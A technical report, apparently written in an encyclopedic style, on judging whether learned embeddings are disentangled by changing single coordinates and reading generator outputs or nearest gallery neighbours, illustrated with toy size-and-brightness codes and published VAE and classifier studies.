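# Testing what a model has disentangled by changing embedding coordinates and reading the nearest neighbours

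## Embeddings, factors and what it means to disentangle them

In machine learning, an embedding is the list of numbers that a trained model uses to represent one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a few seconds of sound. The encoder is the part of the model that computes this list. Each number is called a coordinate, because a list of ten numbers also marks a point in a ten-dimensional space. Distance here means the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

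Embeddings are usually far shorter than the inputs they represent. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) used an encoder to turn colour pictures of video-game characters, each 60 by 60 pixels (10,800 numbers), into embeddings of 22 coordinates. The characters differ in seven factors, which are properties that can each change while the others stay the same: body, arms, hair, gender, armour, leg armour and weapon. An embedding is disentangled if different factors have their own coordinates. For example, one or two of the 22 would depend only on hair and others only on the weapon, so anyone who wanted to give the same character different hair would know which numbers to change. An embedding is entangled if it holds the factors but mixes several of them in the same coordinates, as when every coordinate depends a little on every factor.

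The bare numbers give no hint of which sort they are. One way to find out is to interfere with them:

1. Take the embedding of a real input, the base example, and change one coordinate while leaving the others alone.
2. Decode the altered list, that is, turn it back into something a person can inspect. A generator, a network that produces a new image or text from an embedding, can do this. So can a search through stored real examples for the one whose embedding lies closest.
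3. Compare the result with the base example and note which factors changed.

A change in hair alone suggests that the coordinate encodes hair, while a change in both hair and weapon suggests that it mixes the two. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, partly because of how "disentangled" is defined.

Much of the research on this test uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder and a generator train together. For each input x, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each coordinate, with a mean and a spread, and the generator rebuilds the input from a random draw from those curves. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) describes training as maximising reconstruction quality minus β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), averaged over the data. In this formula, q(z|x) is the input's bell curves, p(z) is a fixed target with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and KL measures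 the mismatch between two distributions. The ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE has β above 1. Kim and Mnih split the averaged penalty into the amount of information the embedding holds about the input and the mismatch between the embeddings as a whole and the independent target. Raising β therefore pushes the coordinates towards independence, which helps to separate factors, but it also reduces the information the embedding holds about the input.

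### Two codes for sixteen objects

A small invented world makes the definitions easier to check. Its objects differ only in size, s, and brightness, b, and each of these takes one of the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so there are sixteen objects. Code A represents an object by the pair (s, b). Code B represents the same object by the pair (u, v), where

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The base example is an object with size 1 and brightness 2. Its embedding is (1, 2) in Code A and about (2.12, −0.71) in Code B. Adding 1 to the size coordinate of Code A gives (2, 2), an object one step larger and just as bright. Adding √2, about 1.41, to u in Code B gives about (3.54, −0.71), the embedding of an object with size 2 and brightness 3, so both properties increase. Adding √2 to v instead gives size 2 and brightness 1, a larger but dimmer object. Changing only u or only v never changes size without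 also changing brightness.

Code B has lost nothing, though. Size is (u + v)/√2 and brightness is (u − v)/√2, so anyone who knows the formulas can read both off exactly. The distances are the same too. Write Δ for the difference between two objects; then

(Δu)² + (Δv)² = ½(Δs + Δb)² + ½(Δs − Δb)² = (Δs)² + (Δb)².

Code B is Code A with its axes rotated by 45 degrees and one of them flipped. Every object has the same neighbours at the same distances in both codes. A method that uses only distances, such as a search for similar items, therefore gives the same results for both, and a training procedure that scores only distances gives them the same score. Ridgeway and Mozer list as an advantage of their own training loss that its value changes when the embedding space rotates. The section on coordinates and directions covers whether the axes deserve this much attention.

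### The definition, taken apart

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) begin their review, *Measuring Disentanglement*, by acknowledging that no definition of disentanglement is universally accepted. Most of the disagreement is about whether each coordinate must match a single factor, each factor must match a single coordinate, or both.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) compares two common definitions of disentanglement. In the first, which goes back to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2013, a change in one coordinate corresponds to a change in one factor. In the second, a change in one factor leads to a change in one coordinate. Two more codes for the sixteen objects show the difference. The code (s, s, b) stores size twice. It meets the first definition because every coordinate carries only one factor, but it fails the second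 because a change in size moves two coordinates. The single number s + 4b runs from 0 to 15 and identifies every object. It meets only the second definition, since a change in size moves one coordinate but that coordinate also carries brightness.

Ridgeway and Mozer call a code modular if each coordinate conveys information about at most one factor, and compact if each factor involves only one or a few coordinates. They add a third condition, explicitness, which requires that a simple rule, such as a linear formula, can recover each factor's value from the code. The table applies strict versions of these three conditions to the codes discussed so far and to (s, 0), a code that drops brightness.

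| Code | One factor per coordinate (modular) | One coordinate per factor (compact) | Factors easy to recover (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A: (s, b) | yes | yes | yes |
| Code B: (u, v) | no | no | yes |
| (s, s, b) | yes | no | yes |
| s + 4b | no | yes | recoverable, but not by a linear formula |
| (s, 0) | yes | size only | size only |

How easy a factor is to recover is a matter of degree. Ridgeway and Mozer point out that reading a factor off one coordinate takes less computation than combining all the coordinates, which takes less than chaining several such combinations. By that measure, Code A is slightly more explicit than Code B, and s + 4b is the least explicit because recovering size from it requires a division and a remainder.

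*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports common agreement that a disentangled embedding should have all three properties, but several of the works that define the terms disagree about compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer reject it as a requirement, partly because some factors need more than one coordinate and partly because forcing a network to find the shortest possible code makes training harder. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compare the definitions algebraically and also reject compactness as a requirement, keeping modularity and explicitness as the defining pair. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, offer a two-way matching that does not require single coordinates. Each factor matches exactly one coordinate or one group of coordinates,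 each group matches exactly one factor, and the groups do not overlap.

The rest of this report uses "disentangled" in this sense, which requires stating the factors and, where groups are involved, the grouping. For the sixteen objects, an embedding (z₁, z₂) is disentangled with respect to size and brightness exactly when z₁ = m₁(s) and z₂ = m₂(b) for some functions m₁ and m₂, or the same with the two coordinates swapped, and different objects never share an embedding. To check this, we can fix s and vary b through its four values; z₁ must not change. Code B fails this check because u rises whenever b does.

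The functions can be anything that keeps different values apart, so a coordinate may stretch or reverse its factor. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, give an example with two binary factors. If the combinations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) map to (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8), no information is lost because all four outputs differ. But the code is entangled, because the first output goes from 1 to 3 when only the second factor changes. A modular code would have to produce (a,c), (a,d), (b,c) and (b,d), with the first value depending only on the first factor.

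The definition also assumes that the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features inside a language model, notes that research on disentanglement generally makes this assumption. If there are three factors and only two coordinates, the factors can't each have their own coordinate.

All of this describes the encoder, but the three-step test examines the decoder's output. The two usually go together, and Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a modular and explicit encoder always has a decoder that recovers each factor from its own part of the code. But a decoder can also do this when the encoder is not modular. For example, an embedding might store the number s + 4b twice, as p and q, with the generator taking size from p and brightness from q. The base example, with size 1 and brightness 2, becomes (9, 9). Raising p to 10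 makes the object larger without changing its brightness, and raising q to 13 makes it brighter without changing its size. The test result is clean, even though p alone determines both size and brightness. Decoded pictures do not reveal copies of a factor that the generator ignores, which matters more for removing a sensitive attribute from an embedding than for building a size slider.

### Entangled or absent

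The code (s, 0) in the last row of the table omits brightness, so two objects that differ only in brightness have the same embedding. Someone who tested only for mixing could easily mistake this failure for success, because changing the working coordinate alters size and never brightness. Zhang and Sugiyama give the extreme case, an encoder that maps every input to one constant. It is useless but perfectly modular, because no coordinate ever responds to the wrong factor.

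Something like this happens in trained models. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE trained on images of two-dimensional shapes that vary in position, scale and orientation. Three of its coordinates carry horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but none carries orientation. Leaving aside the kind of shape, the model still got a perfect score on the disentanglement measure then in common use, because the measure's classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. (The section on measurement covers how to score such cases.) Orientation is absent from this embedding rather than entangled with the other factors. A suitable change of axes or a small trained classifier may recover an entangled factor, as the two formulas do for Code B, but neither can recover a factor that the embedding doesn't contain.

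With a β penalty, there is always a risk that the embedding omits a factor. When Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on the game characters with increasing values of β, modularity improved and explicitness got worse. This fits Kim and Mnih's account, in which the penalty pushes the model both to separate coordinates and to discard information. If a high-β model produces a very clean set of decoded pictures, one should therefore check which known factors never appear in any of them. For each missing factor, one can encode two real inputs that differ only in that factor and see whether their embeddings differ at all.

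### Angles and colours

Each factor so far has fitted on a line from 0 to 3, but an angle does not, because it wraps around. If a single coordinate holds an object's orientation in degrees, 359 and 1 are 358 units apart, although the object has turned by only two degrees. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the same jump at 2π. Ridgeway and Mozer's remedy is to use two coordinates, (sin θ, cos θ), which puts the orientations on a circle. The distance between 359 and 1 degrees is then about 0.03, and opposite orientations are 2 apart.

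This pair is disentangled under the group version of the definition, provided that nothing else affects it, but the one-coordinate test handles it badly. At 0 degrees the pair is (0, 1). Adding 0.5 to the sine and leaving the cosine alone gives (0.5, 1), which is not on the circle and so corresponds to no angle. Turning the object by 30 degrees changes both numbers, giving (0.5, 0.87). The code (s, s, b) has the same problem, since changing one copy of size without the other produces a list that no object has. Zhang and Sugiyama remark that such redundant codes should not be decoded when the copies disagree, and that anyone who wants to move freely through the space must also require every point in it to be meaningful. When a factor occupies a group of coordinates, the perturbation therefore has to change them together, to values that some object could have.

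Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, trained a VAE variant on a grid world in which an object moves about, reappears at the opposite side when it leaves an edge, and steps through a circular range of colours. The model learned roughly one coordinate each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, but these coordinates did not preserve the wrap-around. Their theoretical alternative does preserve it, using two real coordinates per factor, six in all.

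Higgins and colleagues also conclude that rotation of a solid object in three dimensions is one factor, not three, because the effect of a turn about one axis depends on turns about the others. For example, turning a book by 90 degrees about one axis and then about a perpendicular one leaves it in a different orientation from the same two turns in the opposite order. By their account, an embedding can represent rotation in a group of coordinates separate from those for colour, but cannot split it into three independent factors. If a test reports that the three rotation axes are entangled, the result therefore reflects how rotation works and is not evidence of a fault in the model.

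Colour raises a different difficulty because people describe it in more than one way. Halving the red value of an orange pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 0 gives (100, 100, 0), a dark yellow. This moves the hue from 30 to 60 degrees on the colour wheel and halves the brightness, if brightness is measured by the largest of the three values. A red-green-blue embedding is therefore entangled with respect to hue and brightness, but disentangled with respect to the amounts of red, green and blue light, which have one coordinate each. If the factors are position, shape and colour, the three values form a single group, and mixing within that group does not count as entanglement. Higgins and colleagues define an embedding as disentangled only with respect to a particular way of dividing up the possible changes. In their grid world, an embedding with one group of coordinates for position and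 one for colour is disentangled if position counts as one factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count separately.

The same move does not work for Code B in the sixteen-object world. If we declare its factors to be the sum s + b and the difference s − b, they cannot vary independently as size and brightness can. A sum of 6, for example, occurs only when both values are 3, which forces the difference to be 0. So although the definition is relative to a list of factors, some lists are better than others.

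Even with the list of factors fixed, entanglement between two factors can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested several image encoders on hue, saturation and brightness by changing one and checking whether estimates of another changed too. For SimCLR, an encoder trained without labels, estimates of saturation shifted when brightness changed, but estimates of brightness held steady when saturation changed. DINO, also trained without labels, kept all three well separated. Reporting that size and brightness are entangled is therefore incomplete without specifying which one disturbs the other.

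### Factors that never come apart

The definition is hardest to apply when factors are correlated, which is also the most common case outside the laboratory. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use this example to separate two senses of "independent". We can imagine foot length changing while height stays fixed, but in a collection of photographs the two rise together. An encoder trained on such photographs may well learn one coordinate for overall size.

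They tested this with 4,260 models trained on image sets in which they had deliberately linked pairs of factors. In one set, the size of an object was linked to the direction of view. Even in the best-scoring of the 180 models trained on the strongly linked version, two coordinates each carried a mixture of size and direction. One followed the line along which the two factors rise together, and the other followed the smaller variation across that line. These learned coordinates are roughly those of Code B. They also prove that under their assumptions a VAE-style model with independent coordinates can match linked data perfectly only if it is entangled. A disentangled model would produce every combination of the two factors, including the ones that hardly ever occur, so it would fit the data less well.

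The wording of the definition also fails when factors are linked. Suppose that only the ten objects whose size and brightness differ by at most 1 exist. In Code A, a size coordinate of 3 now implies that brightness is 2 or 3. The coordinate "conveys information" about two factors, so Code A is no longer modular by Ridgeway and Mozer's phrasing, although the encoder has not changed. Almudévar and Ortega fix this by requiring that the coordinate give no further information about the other factors once the value of its own factor is known. Code A passes, because someone who already knows that s = 3 learns nothing more from the coordinate. Code B fails, because someone who knows that s = 2 can compute b exactly from u. This seems the right fix, and it agrees with the original wording whenever the factors are independent.

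Other definitions either build statistics in or leave them out. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines disentanglement as statistical independence, so that the probability of an observation splits into a product of one-dimensional pieces. Independence by itself would not always single out Code A. If size and brightness followed independent bell curves of equal width, u and v would also be independent. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on the observation, whatever their probabilities. In their simplest criterion, each factor controls its own set of pixels. A looser one allows the sets to overlap as long as neither contains the other. Size and brightness fail both criteria for a uniformly lit disc on a dark background, because a small change in size affects only pixels at the rim, while a change in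 brightness affects those and the rest of the disc. Matthes and colleagues offer further criteria for other kinds of interaction, and state that there is no single universal notion.

Their theory still requires that each factor can change slightly on its own, whatever its current value. If size and brightness were always equal, only four of the sixteen objects would exist, v would be 0 for all of them, and a single number would describe the world completely. Anyone who still counted two factors because they could imagine a large dim object would be relying on their own knowledge of objects. The test would have no real example of a large dim object to return.

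## Changing one coordinate and regenerating the input

A generator outputs something for any list of numbers, whether or not a matching object exists, so the test is easy to run. Here G is the generator, z is the embedding of a base example x, and z′ is z with one coordinate changed. A traversal computes G(z′) for a series of changes to that coordinate and sets the outputs side by side.

One should compare G(z′) with G(z), the reconstruction from the unaltered embedding, not with x. High-β models discard information, so a freckle or an armrest may be missing from every reconstruction, and comparing G(z′) with x would make that loss look like an effect of the perturbation. In a VAE it also helps to use the mean of each bell curve as the embedding, because a new random draw would change all the coordinates meant to stay fixed.

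### Where traversals come from

Researchers were publishing rows of this kind by 2015. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) reprints examples from Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) and Chen and colleagues (2016) to compare with its own.

The same group had already used traversals in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016). They trained a VAE with ten coordinates and β = 4 on 737,280 simple images covering every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 orientations. They then fixed nine coordinates at their values for a real image and varied the remaining one from −3 to 3. One coordinate moved the shape sideways, one moved it up and down, and one resized it. Two more rotated it, apparently as a sine and cosine pair, and the other five had no effect.

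The 2017 paper extended this to photographs of faces. Higgins and colleagues found that the plain VAE mixed head direction with expression, gender and glasses. A β-VAE with β = 250 separated head direction, expression and hairstyle. But they also list a transition from an elderly man to a younger woman as a factor the model discovered. Age and gender can vary independently, so that coordinate entangles them.

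Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, applied the idea to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each digit has its own capsule, a vector of 16 numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction represents how the digit looks. They trained a decoder to redraw the digit from its capsule, then changed one number at a time, in steps of 0.05, by up to 0.25 either way. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others changed two properties at once, such as scale and stroke thickness, and some affected only part of the digit. In a 6, for example, different numbers controlled the length of the upper stroke and the size of the loop.

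*Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Mercatali and Freitas, 2021) describes traversals as standard procedure for images. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) still describes them as widely used.

### Range and step size

The capsule traversals covered a twelfth of the range of the β-VAE traversals, but the changes were large relative to the numbers being changed. A capsule's length never exceeds 1, so its 16 numbers have a typical size of at most 0.25 (16 × 0.25² = 1). A change of 0.25 can double a number of that size or reduce it to zero. In a VAE coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, the same change is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

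The units of a coordinate are arbitrary. If Code A stored size s as 100s and brightness b as b/100, it would still be disentangled, but adding 1 to the first coordinate would raise the size by a hundredth of a level, too little to see. Adding 1 to the second would require an object 100 levels brighter, which doesn't exist. A tester who ignored the units would wrongly conclude that the first coordinate does nothing and that changing the second destroys the picture.

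The remedy is to measure how much each coordinate varies over many real inputs and set the steps as fractions of that spread. Size and brightness each have a standard deviation of about 1.12 among the sixteen objects, so a step of one standard deviation moves either property by 1.12 levels, whatever the scale of its coordinate. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) rescales coordinates in the same way before applying a new training criterion that aligns factors with coordinates, because scale is irrelevant to the criterion.

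In a VAE, the standard deviation of the encoder's noise gives a second way to judge the size of a step. *disentangled vae*, a public replication of the β-VAE experiments, lists a variance of 0.0002 for the coordinate that carries horizontal position and about 0.95 for an unused one. A step of 0.1 is therefore about seven standard deviations in the position coordinate and a tenth of one in the unused coordinate. Training exposes the generator to random shifts of nearly 1 in the unused coordinate, so it learns to ignore them, but a shift of 0.1 in the position coordinate normally means a different image.

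VAE training pushes every coordinate towards a standard deviation of 1, but some end up much narrower. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, found this in VAEs trained on squares, circles and triangles, and stopped using a fixed range of −3 to 3. They instead varied each coordinate from 1.5 times its lowest value in a batch of 128 images to 1.5 times its highest. This adapts the range to the coordinate, but extends it well past the values in the batch. It works only if those values fall on both sides of zero. For a coordinate that ran from 2 to 4, the rule would give a range of 3 to 6 and miss the lower half.

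The new values can also come from real inputs. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, encode two real test items and move the first embedding towards the second, one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate ends at a value that occurs in the data, although the combination may not. In Code B, for example, the object with size 1 and brightness 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0, while the object with size 3 and brightness 0 has v = 2.12. Giving the first object the second one's v produces a size of 2.5 and a brightness of −0.5, which no object has. Zhang and colleagues also keep each coordinate at its new value when they move the next, so every change after the first starts from an already altered embedding.

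Step size can determine which factor appears to change. In the one-number code s + 4b, the object with size 1 and brightness 1 has the embedding 5. Adding 1 gives 6, an object one level larger with the same brightness. Adding 4 gives 9, an object one level brighter with the same size. Someone who tried only one of these steps might label the coordinate "size" or "brightness", depending on which step they chose. A traversal from 0 to 15 in steps of 1 shows that the coordinate mixes the two factors, because size climbs from 0 to 3 and then drops back to 0 each time brightness rises. Traversals therefore work best with small steps over a wide range.

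### How many base examples

Some traversals don't start from a real example. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) varies one coordinate from −3 to 3 while holding all the others at 0. Zero is the centre of a VAE's target distribution, but there may be no real input there. Even if there is, a traversal from a single starting point shows only what the coordinate does near that point.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained two models on pictures of a soft blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model with β = 150 used two coordinates, and small steps in either always moved the blob a little. The plain VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates. Small steps usually had small, consistent effects there too, but at certain points the blob jumped or moved in an inconsistent direction, and near these points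 the picture sometimes contained two blobs. A tester who took only small steps from a single picture away from these points could have missed the problem.

If a coordinate behaves differently for a fraction p of inputs, n randomly chosen base examples all miss the exception with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, ten examples miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the risk below 5%. When the factors are known, choosing the base examples deliberately works better. In the code s + 4b, adding 1 changes size cleanly except for objects of size 3, so four base examples, one of each size, are certain to include an exception.

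### The four outcomes

The table shows the possible results on the toy codes. Each pair gives an object's size and then its brightness.

| Outcome | Code and perturbation | Base example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | (s, 0): add 1 to the second coordinate | (1, 1) | still size 1; brightness was never stored |
| One factor changes | Code A: add 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
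| Several factors change | Code B: add √2 to the first coordinate | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| The effect depends on the base example | s + 4b: add 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| | | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |

**If nothing changes**, the result supports only the claim that the generator ignores the coordinate over the range tested. The coordinate may be empty, like the second one in (s, 0), or it may hold a copy of a factor that the generator takes from elsewhere. The step may also be too small, or the change may be invisible, as when a square turns by 90 degrees.

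If the encoder gives the coordinate almost the same bell curve for every input, the coordinate is empty, as were the five inactive coordinates in the 2016 model of Higgins and colleagues. If the curve varies from input to input, the coordinate contains information, but either the generator isn't using it or the step was too small to show it.

If only one factor changes, the generator uses this coordinate to control that factor and none of the other listed factors, for the base examples tested. Other coordinates may also control it, as Vemishetty and Arora point out that two clean coordinates can encode the same factor. A tester must therefore try every coordinate before calling the whole embedding disentangled. Even then, the result concerns only the generator, as the example with two copies of s + 4b showed.

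**Several factors change.** In Code B, adding √2 to u changes the embedding from (√2, 0), which represents the object (1, 1), to (2√2, 0), which represents (2, 2). If the list of factors is sound, this is good evidence that the coordinate mixes size and brightness, but it is not evidence that either factor is missing.

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) gives a thorough example of this outcome. The study trained 130 β-VAEs on images that varied in rotation and lighting, and ranked them with an automatic score that requires no labels. In the top-ranked models, varying any single coordinate from −2.5 to 2.5 changed both rotation and lighting. The study also tested the encoder on 100 images with the same lighting and different rotations, and on 100 with the same rotation. A coordinate devoted to lighting should stay nearly constant over the first set, and one devoted to rotation should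 stay nearly constant over the second. The top-ranked models had no such coordinates. This test doesn't involve the generator, so a fault in the generator can't explain the mixing.

**The effect depends on the base example.** The simplest explanation is that the coordinate mixes factors in a complicated way, as s + 4b does. But a coordinate in a disentangled group can also behave like this. An example is the pair (sin θ, cos θ) with a generator that uses only the point's direction and ignores its distance from the origin. Adding 0.5 to the sine of an object at 0 degrees gives (0.5, 1), which the generator draws at about 27 degrees. Adding 0.5 to the sine of an object at 90 degrees gives (1.5, 0), which it still draws at 90 degrees.

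The same factor can change in every base example even when the change looks different in each. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes adding or removing objects such as trees and doors by switching small sets of units on or off in a network that generates scenes. An added object looks different depending on its surroundings. Doors added to a brick wall and a wooden wall have different pixels, but they count as the same change if the factor is the presence of a door. It is therefore better to record which factors changed in each base example, and to report the share of base examples that gave each result, than to average the pixel differences.

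### Letters and their places

Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position*, applied the test to a problem whose factors are easy to name, the identity and position of each letter in a word. Their words were the 62 strings of one to five letters that use only A and B. They drew each string in white on black at different heights, horizontal positions and letter spacings, for a total of 11,904 images. Because the spacing varied, a letter's location in the image did not determine its place in the string.

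They trained β-VAEs with many settings and examined one with β = 4 and 32 coordinates, which was among those that best balanced reconstruction and disentanglement. For several training images, they set each coordinate in turn to a series of levels and decoded the result. In the ideal scheme they describe, each place in the string has its own coordinate, whose level determines the letter there. Raising the coordinate for the third place might turn AAA into AAB. Since the strings vary in length, such a coordinate would also need a level for "no letter".

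The 32 coordinates did not fully separate the identity of letters from their position. Raising coordinate 22 shifted the string vertically but also changed some of the letters. Raising coordinate 3 added letters in some cases, although the coordinate also seemed to encode letter identity. Raising coordinate 23 changed a letter's identity, again only in some cases.

This result is weak evidence on its own, because a test of single coordinates could miss factors encoded across groups of coordinates. Bianchi and colleagues also withheld some combinations from training and checked whether the models could reconstruct them. Most of the best models did well on strings at unseen locations in the image, with average accuracy above 90%. They did much worse on unseen combinations of a letter and its position in the string. For example, when no training string had a B in fifth position, the models tended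 to draw an A there. A model that had learned letter and position as separate properties, in whatever coordinates, should have done better. Across the best models, accuracy on these unseen combinations was not clearly related to a score for how far each coordinate carries a single factor (correlation 0.13, p = 0.26).

### Sentences with known factors

A generator can move a shape by a fraction of its width, but it can change a sentence only by swapping, adding or removing words. A traversal in a text model may therefore leave the sentence unchanged for several steps and then change it abruptly.

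Zhang and colleagues tested one coordinate at a time on strings such as "A9 B17 C13 D3", in which each of the four letters takes a number from 1 to 20. These numbers are the factors. They first built an ideal embedding by hand, with one coordinate per letter. As expected, moving each coordinate changed only one number.

They then tested two trained VAEs, each with four coordinates and each the best of its group on a different disentanglement score. In the first, one coordinate changed the number after A. In the second, one coordinate changed the numbers after both A and B. The other three coordinates did nothing in either model. In both models, the numbers after C and D were the same at the end as at the start, even though the two endpoints came from different test strings. Two randomly chosen strings agree on both numbers only about once in 400 pairs, so almost certainly these factors were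 missing from the embeddings or the generators weren't using them, which is a different failure from entanglement. Zhang and colleagues suspect the generators are partly responsible. A text generator uses the preceding words to produce each new one, and it can learn to rely on those instead of the embedding.

Mercatali and Freitas compared nine models on 37,000 synthetic sentences labelled with nine grammatical factors, including tense, negation, gender and the number of the subject. They changed one coordinate at a time and decoded the resulting sentences. They counted a factor as disentangled only if it changed with the coordinate while the other eight stayed the same. Their own model, which gives each factor a coordinate with as many settings as the factor has values (three for tense, two for negation), separated eight of the nine. The best model with continuous coordinates separated seven,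 and the β-VAE separated four. No model separated verb style, the difference between forms such as "attending" and "to attend".

The decoded sentences are more informative than the counts. From the base sentence "you will not attend the party", the tense coordinate of Mercatali and Freitas's model gave "you did not attend the party" and "you do not attend the party". A competing model, JointVAE, gave "you did not join the wedding", which changes the verb and object as well as the tense. The β-VAE gave "you will not sign the paper", which changes the verb and object but not the tense. Mercatali and Freitas mark both failures as entangled, but JointVAE's coordinate does control tense along with other things, while the β-VAE's shows no sign of controlling tense.

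The comparison also favours their model, because they gave it the number of factors and the number of values for each, but gave the continuous models only the number of factors. The result shows that a traversal can change one factor of a text while leaving the others fixed, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would find the same factors without help.

### Models without a generator of their own

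Later work extended the test to image classifiers, which have no generator because they learn only to output labels. *Linking in Style* (2024) changes single units of a classifier step by step and renders each change as a picture. Some units controlled recognisable properties, such as gender or colour, and one changed the size of the cap in several kinds of fungus. The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect by eye, so the study also measures the effect of each change automatically.

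Another approach is to train the generator after the encoder. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues did this in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (2021) with three encoders: one untrained, one trained to predict a single quantity from images of simple shapes, and one trained to predict ten. They froze each encoder, trained a new generator to rebuild the images from its embeddings, and ran traversals from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some of the ten-task encoder's coordinates cleanly controlled position or scale, while even a slight change to any of the single-task encoder's coordinates degraded the picture.

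A degraded picture doesn't fit any of the four outcomes, because the tester can no longer tell which factors it shows. The pictures generated from the single-task encoder's embeddings were blurry even when no coordinate was changed, which suggests that the embeddings had lost much of the information about the image. But the new generator was trained only on unaltered embeddings, so it may have handled altered ones badly. Returning the nearest real example instead avoids blurry pictures, but the result depends on which examples are available.

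## Finding the nearest real example to an altered embedding

Nearest-neighbour decoding searches a gallery, a set of real examples with stored embeddings, and returns the example whose embedding is closest to the altered vector. It needs only the gallery, so it works even for models that have no generator.

If the gallery has labels, the tester can use them to see which factors changed instead of judging by eye. But the altered vector rarely matches a stored embedding exactly, so the returned example usually differs from it on coordinates the tester didn't change.

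Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Disentangled Representations for Recommendation*, used this form of the test on products from Taobao, Alibaba's online shop. Their model, MacridVAE, learns embeddings from records of which shoppers clicked on which items. They gradually changed one of an item's ten coordinates and listed real items with embeddings similar to the altered one. Changing one coordinate gave a row of bags that varied in size, and changing another gave bags that varied in colour. With a third, the items changed from chicken to beef, mutton and seafood. They add that not every coordinate had a meaning people could recognise.

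### The switching rule

Let x be the embedding of the base example and y the embedding of some other example in the gallery. Add δ to coordinate i of x. The altered vector is now at a squared distance of δ² from x, and its squared distance from y is

‖y − x‖² − 2δ(y − x)ᵢ + δ².

Here ‖y − x‖ is the ordinary distance between the two examples and (y − x)ᵢ is their difference on coordinate i alone. The δ² cancels in the comparison, so y is closer than x only if

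δ(y − x)ᵢ > ½‖y − x‖².

The left side of the switching rule depends only on the coordinate that the tester changed, while the right side depends on the differences across all coordinates.

To see how long a step has to be, suppose that δ is positive and that y lies above x by a gap g on coordinate i. Let r be the distance between them over all the other coordinates. The rule becomes

δ > ½(g + r²/g).

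If y matches x perfectly on the other coordinates, r is 0 and the step must cover more than half the gap. Any mismatch raises the threshold. For a given r, the threshold is smallest when g equals r, where it is also r, so an example that differs from the base by r on the untouched coordinates can't replace the base after a step shorter than r. A step shorter than half the distance from the base to its closest neighbour never changes the result.

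Small steps return the base example. This may mean only that the step was too short to reach another example in the gallery, even if the coordinate encodes size perfectly, whereas an unchanged picture from a generator is some evidence that the generator does not use the coordinate.

The problem gets worse with more coordinates. Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. On each untouched coordinate, the squared difference between two random examples averages 2. An example that lies 2 above the base on the tested coordinate is therefore at a squared distance of about 4 + 198 = 202 from the base. The step must exceed 202/4, or about 50 standard deviations, before the altered embedding is closer to that example than to the base. With only two coordinates and the same gap of 2, the step would need to exceed only about 1.5.

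Real embeddings are usually less extreme than this. As *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains, data with many coordinates tends to lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, so a large gallery contains much closer neighbours than it would if the coordinates were independent. Increasing the step gradually and recording where the result first changes is still useful. A fixed step may be too short for one coordinate and long enough for another merely because the gallery has more examples along the second.

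With the base excluded, the nearest neighbour is the example whose embedding y has the largest value of 2δ(y − x)ᵢ − ‖y − x‖². As the step δ gets longer, a high value on coordinate i matters more relative to closeness to the base, so the nearest neighbour may differ from the base in other ways.

### Gaps in the gallery

The table shows the results of the search on the sixteen objects. Each search starts from the object with size 1 and brightness 1 and changes the first coordinate of its embedding. Code A stores size and brightness separately, and Code B stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2.

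| Code | Gallery | Step | Object returned (size, brightness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all sixteen objects | 0.4 | (1, 1) |
| A | all sixteen objects | 1.1 | (2, 1) |
| A | only objects with brightness at least equal to size | 0.9 | (1, 1) |
| A | only objects with brightness at least equal to size | 1.1 | (2, 2) |
| B | all sixteen objects | 0.8 | (2, 2) |
| B | all except (2, 2) | 0.8 | (2, 1) or (1, 2), tied |
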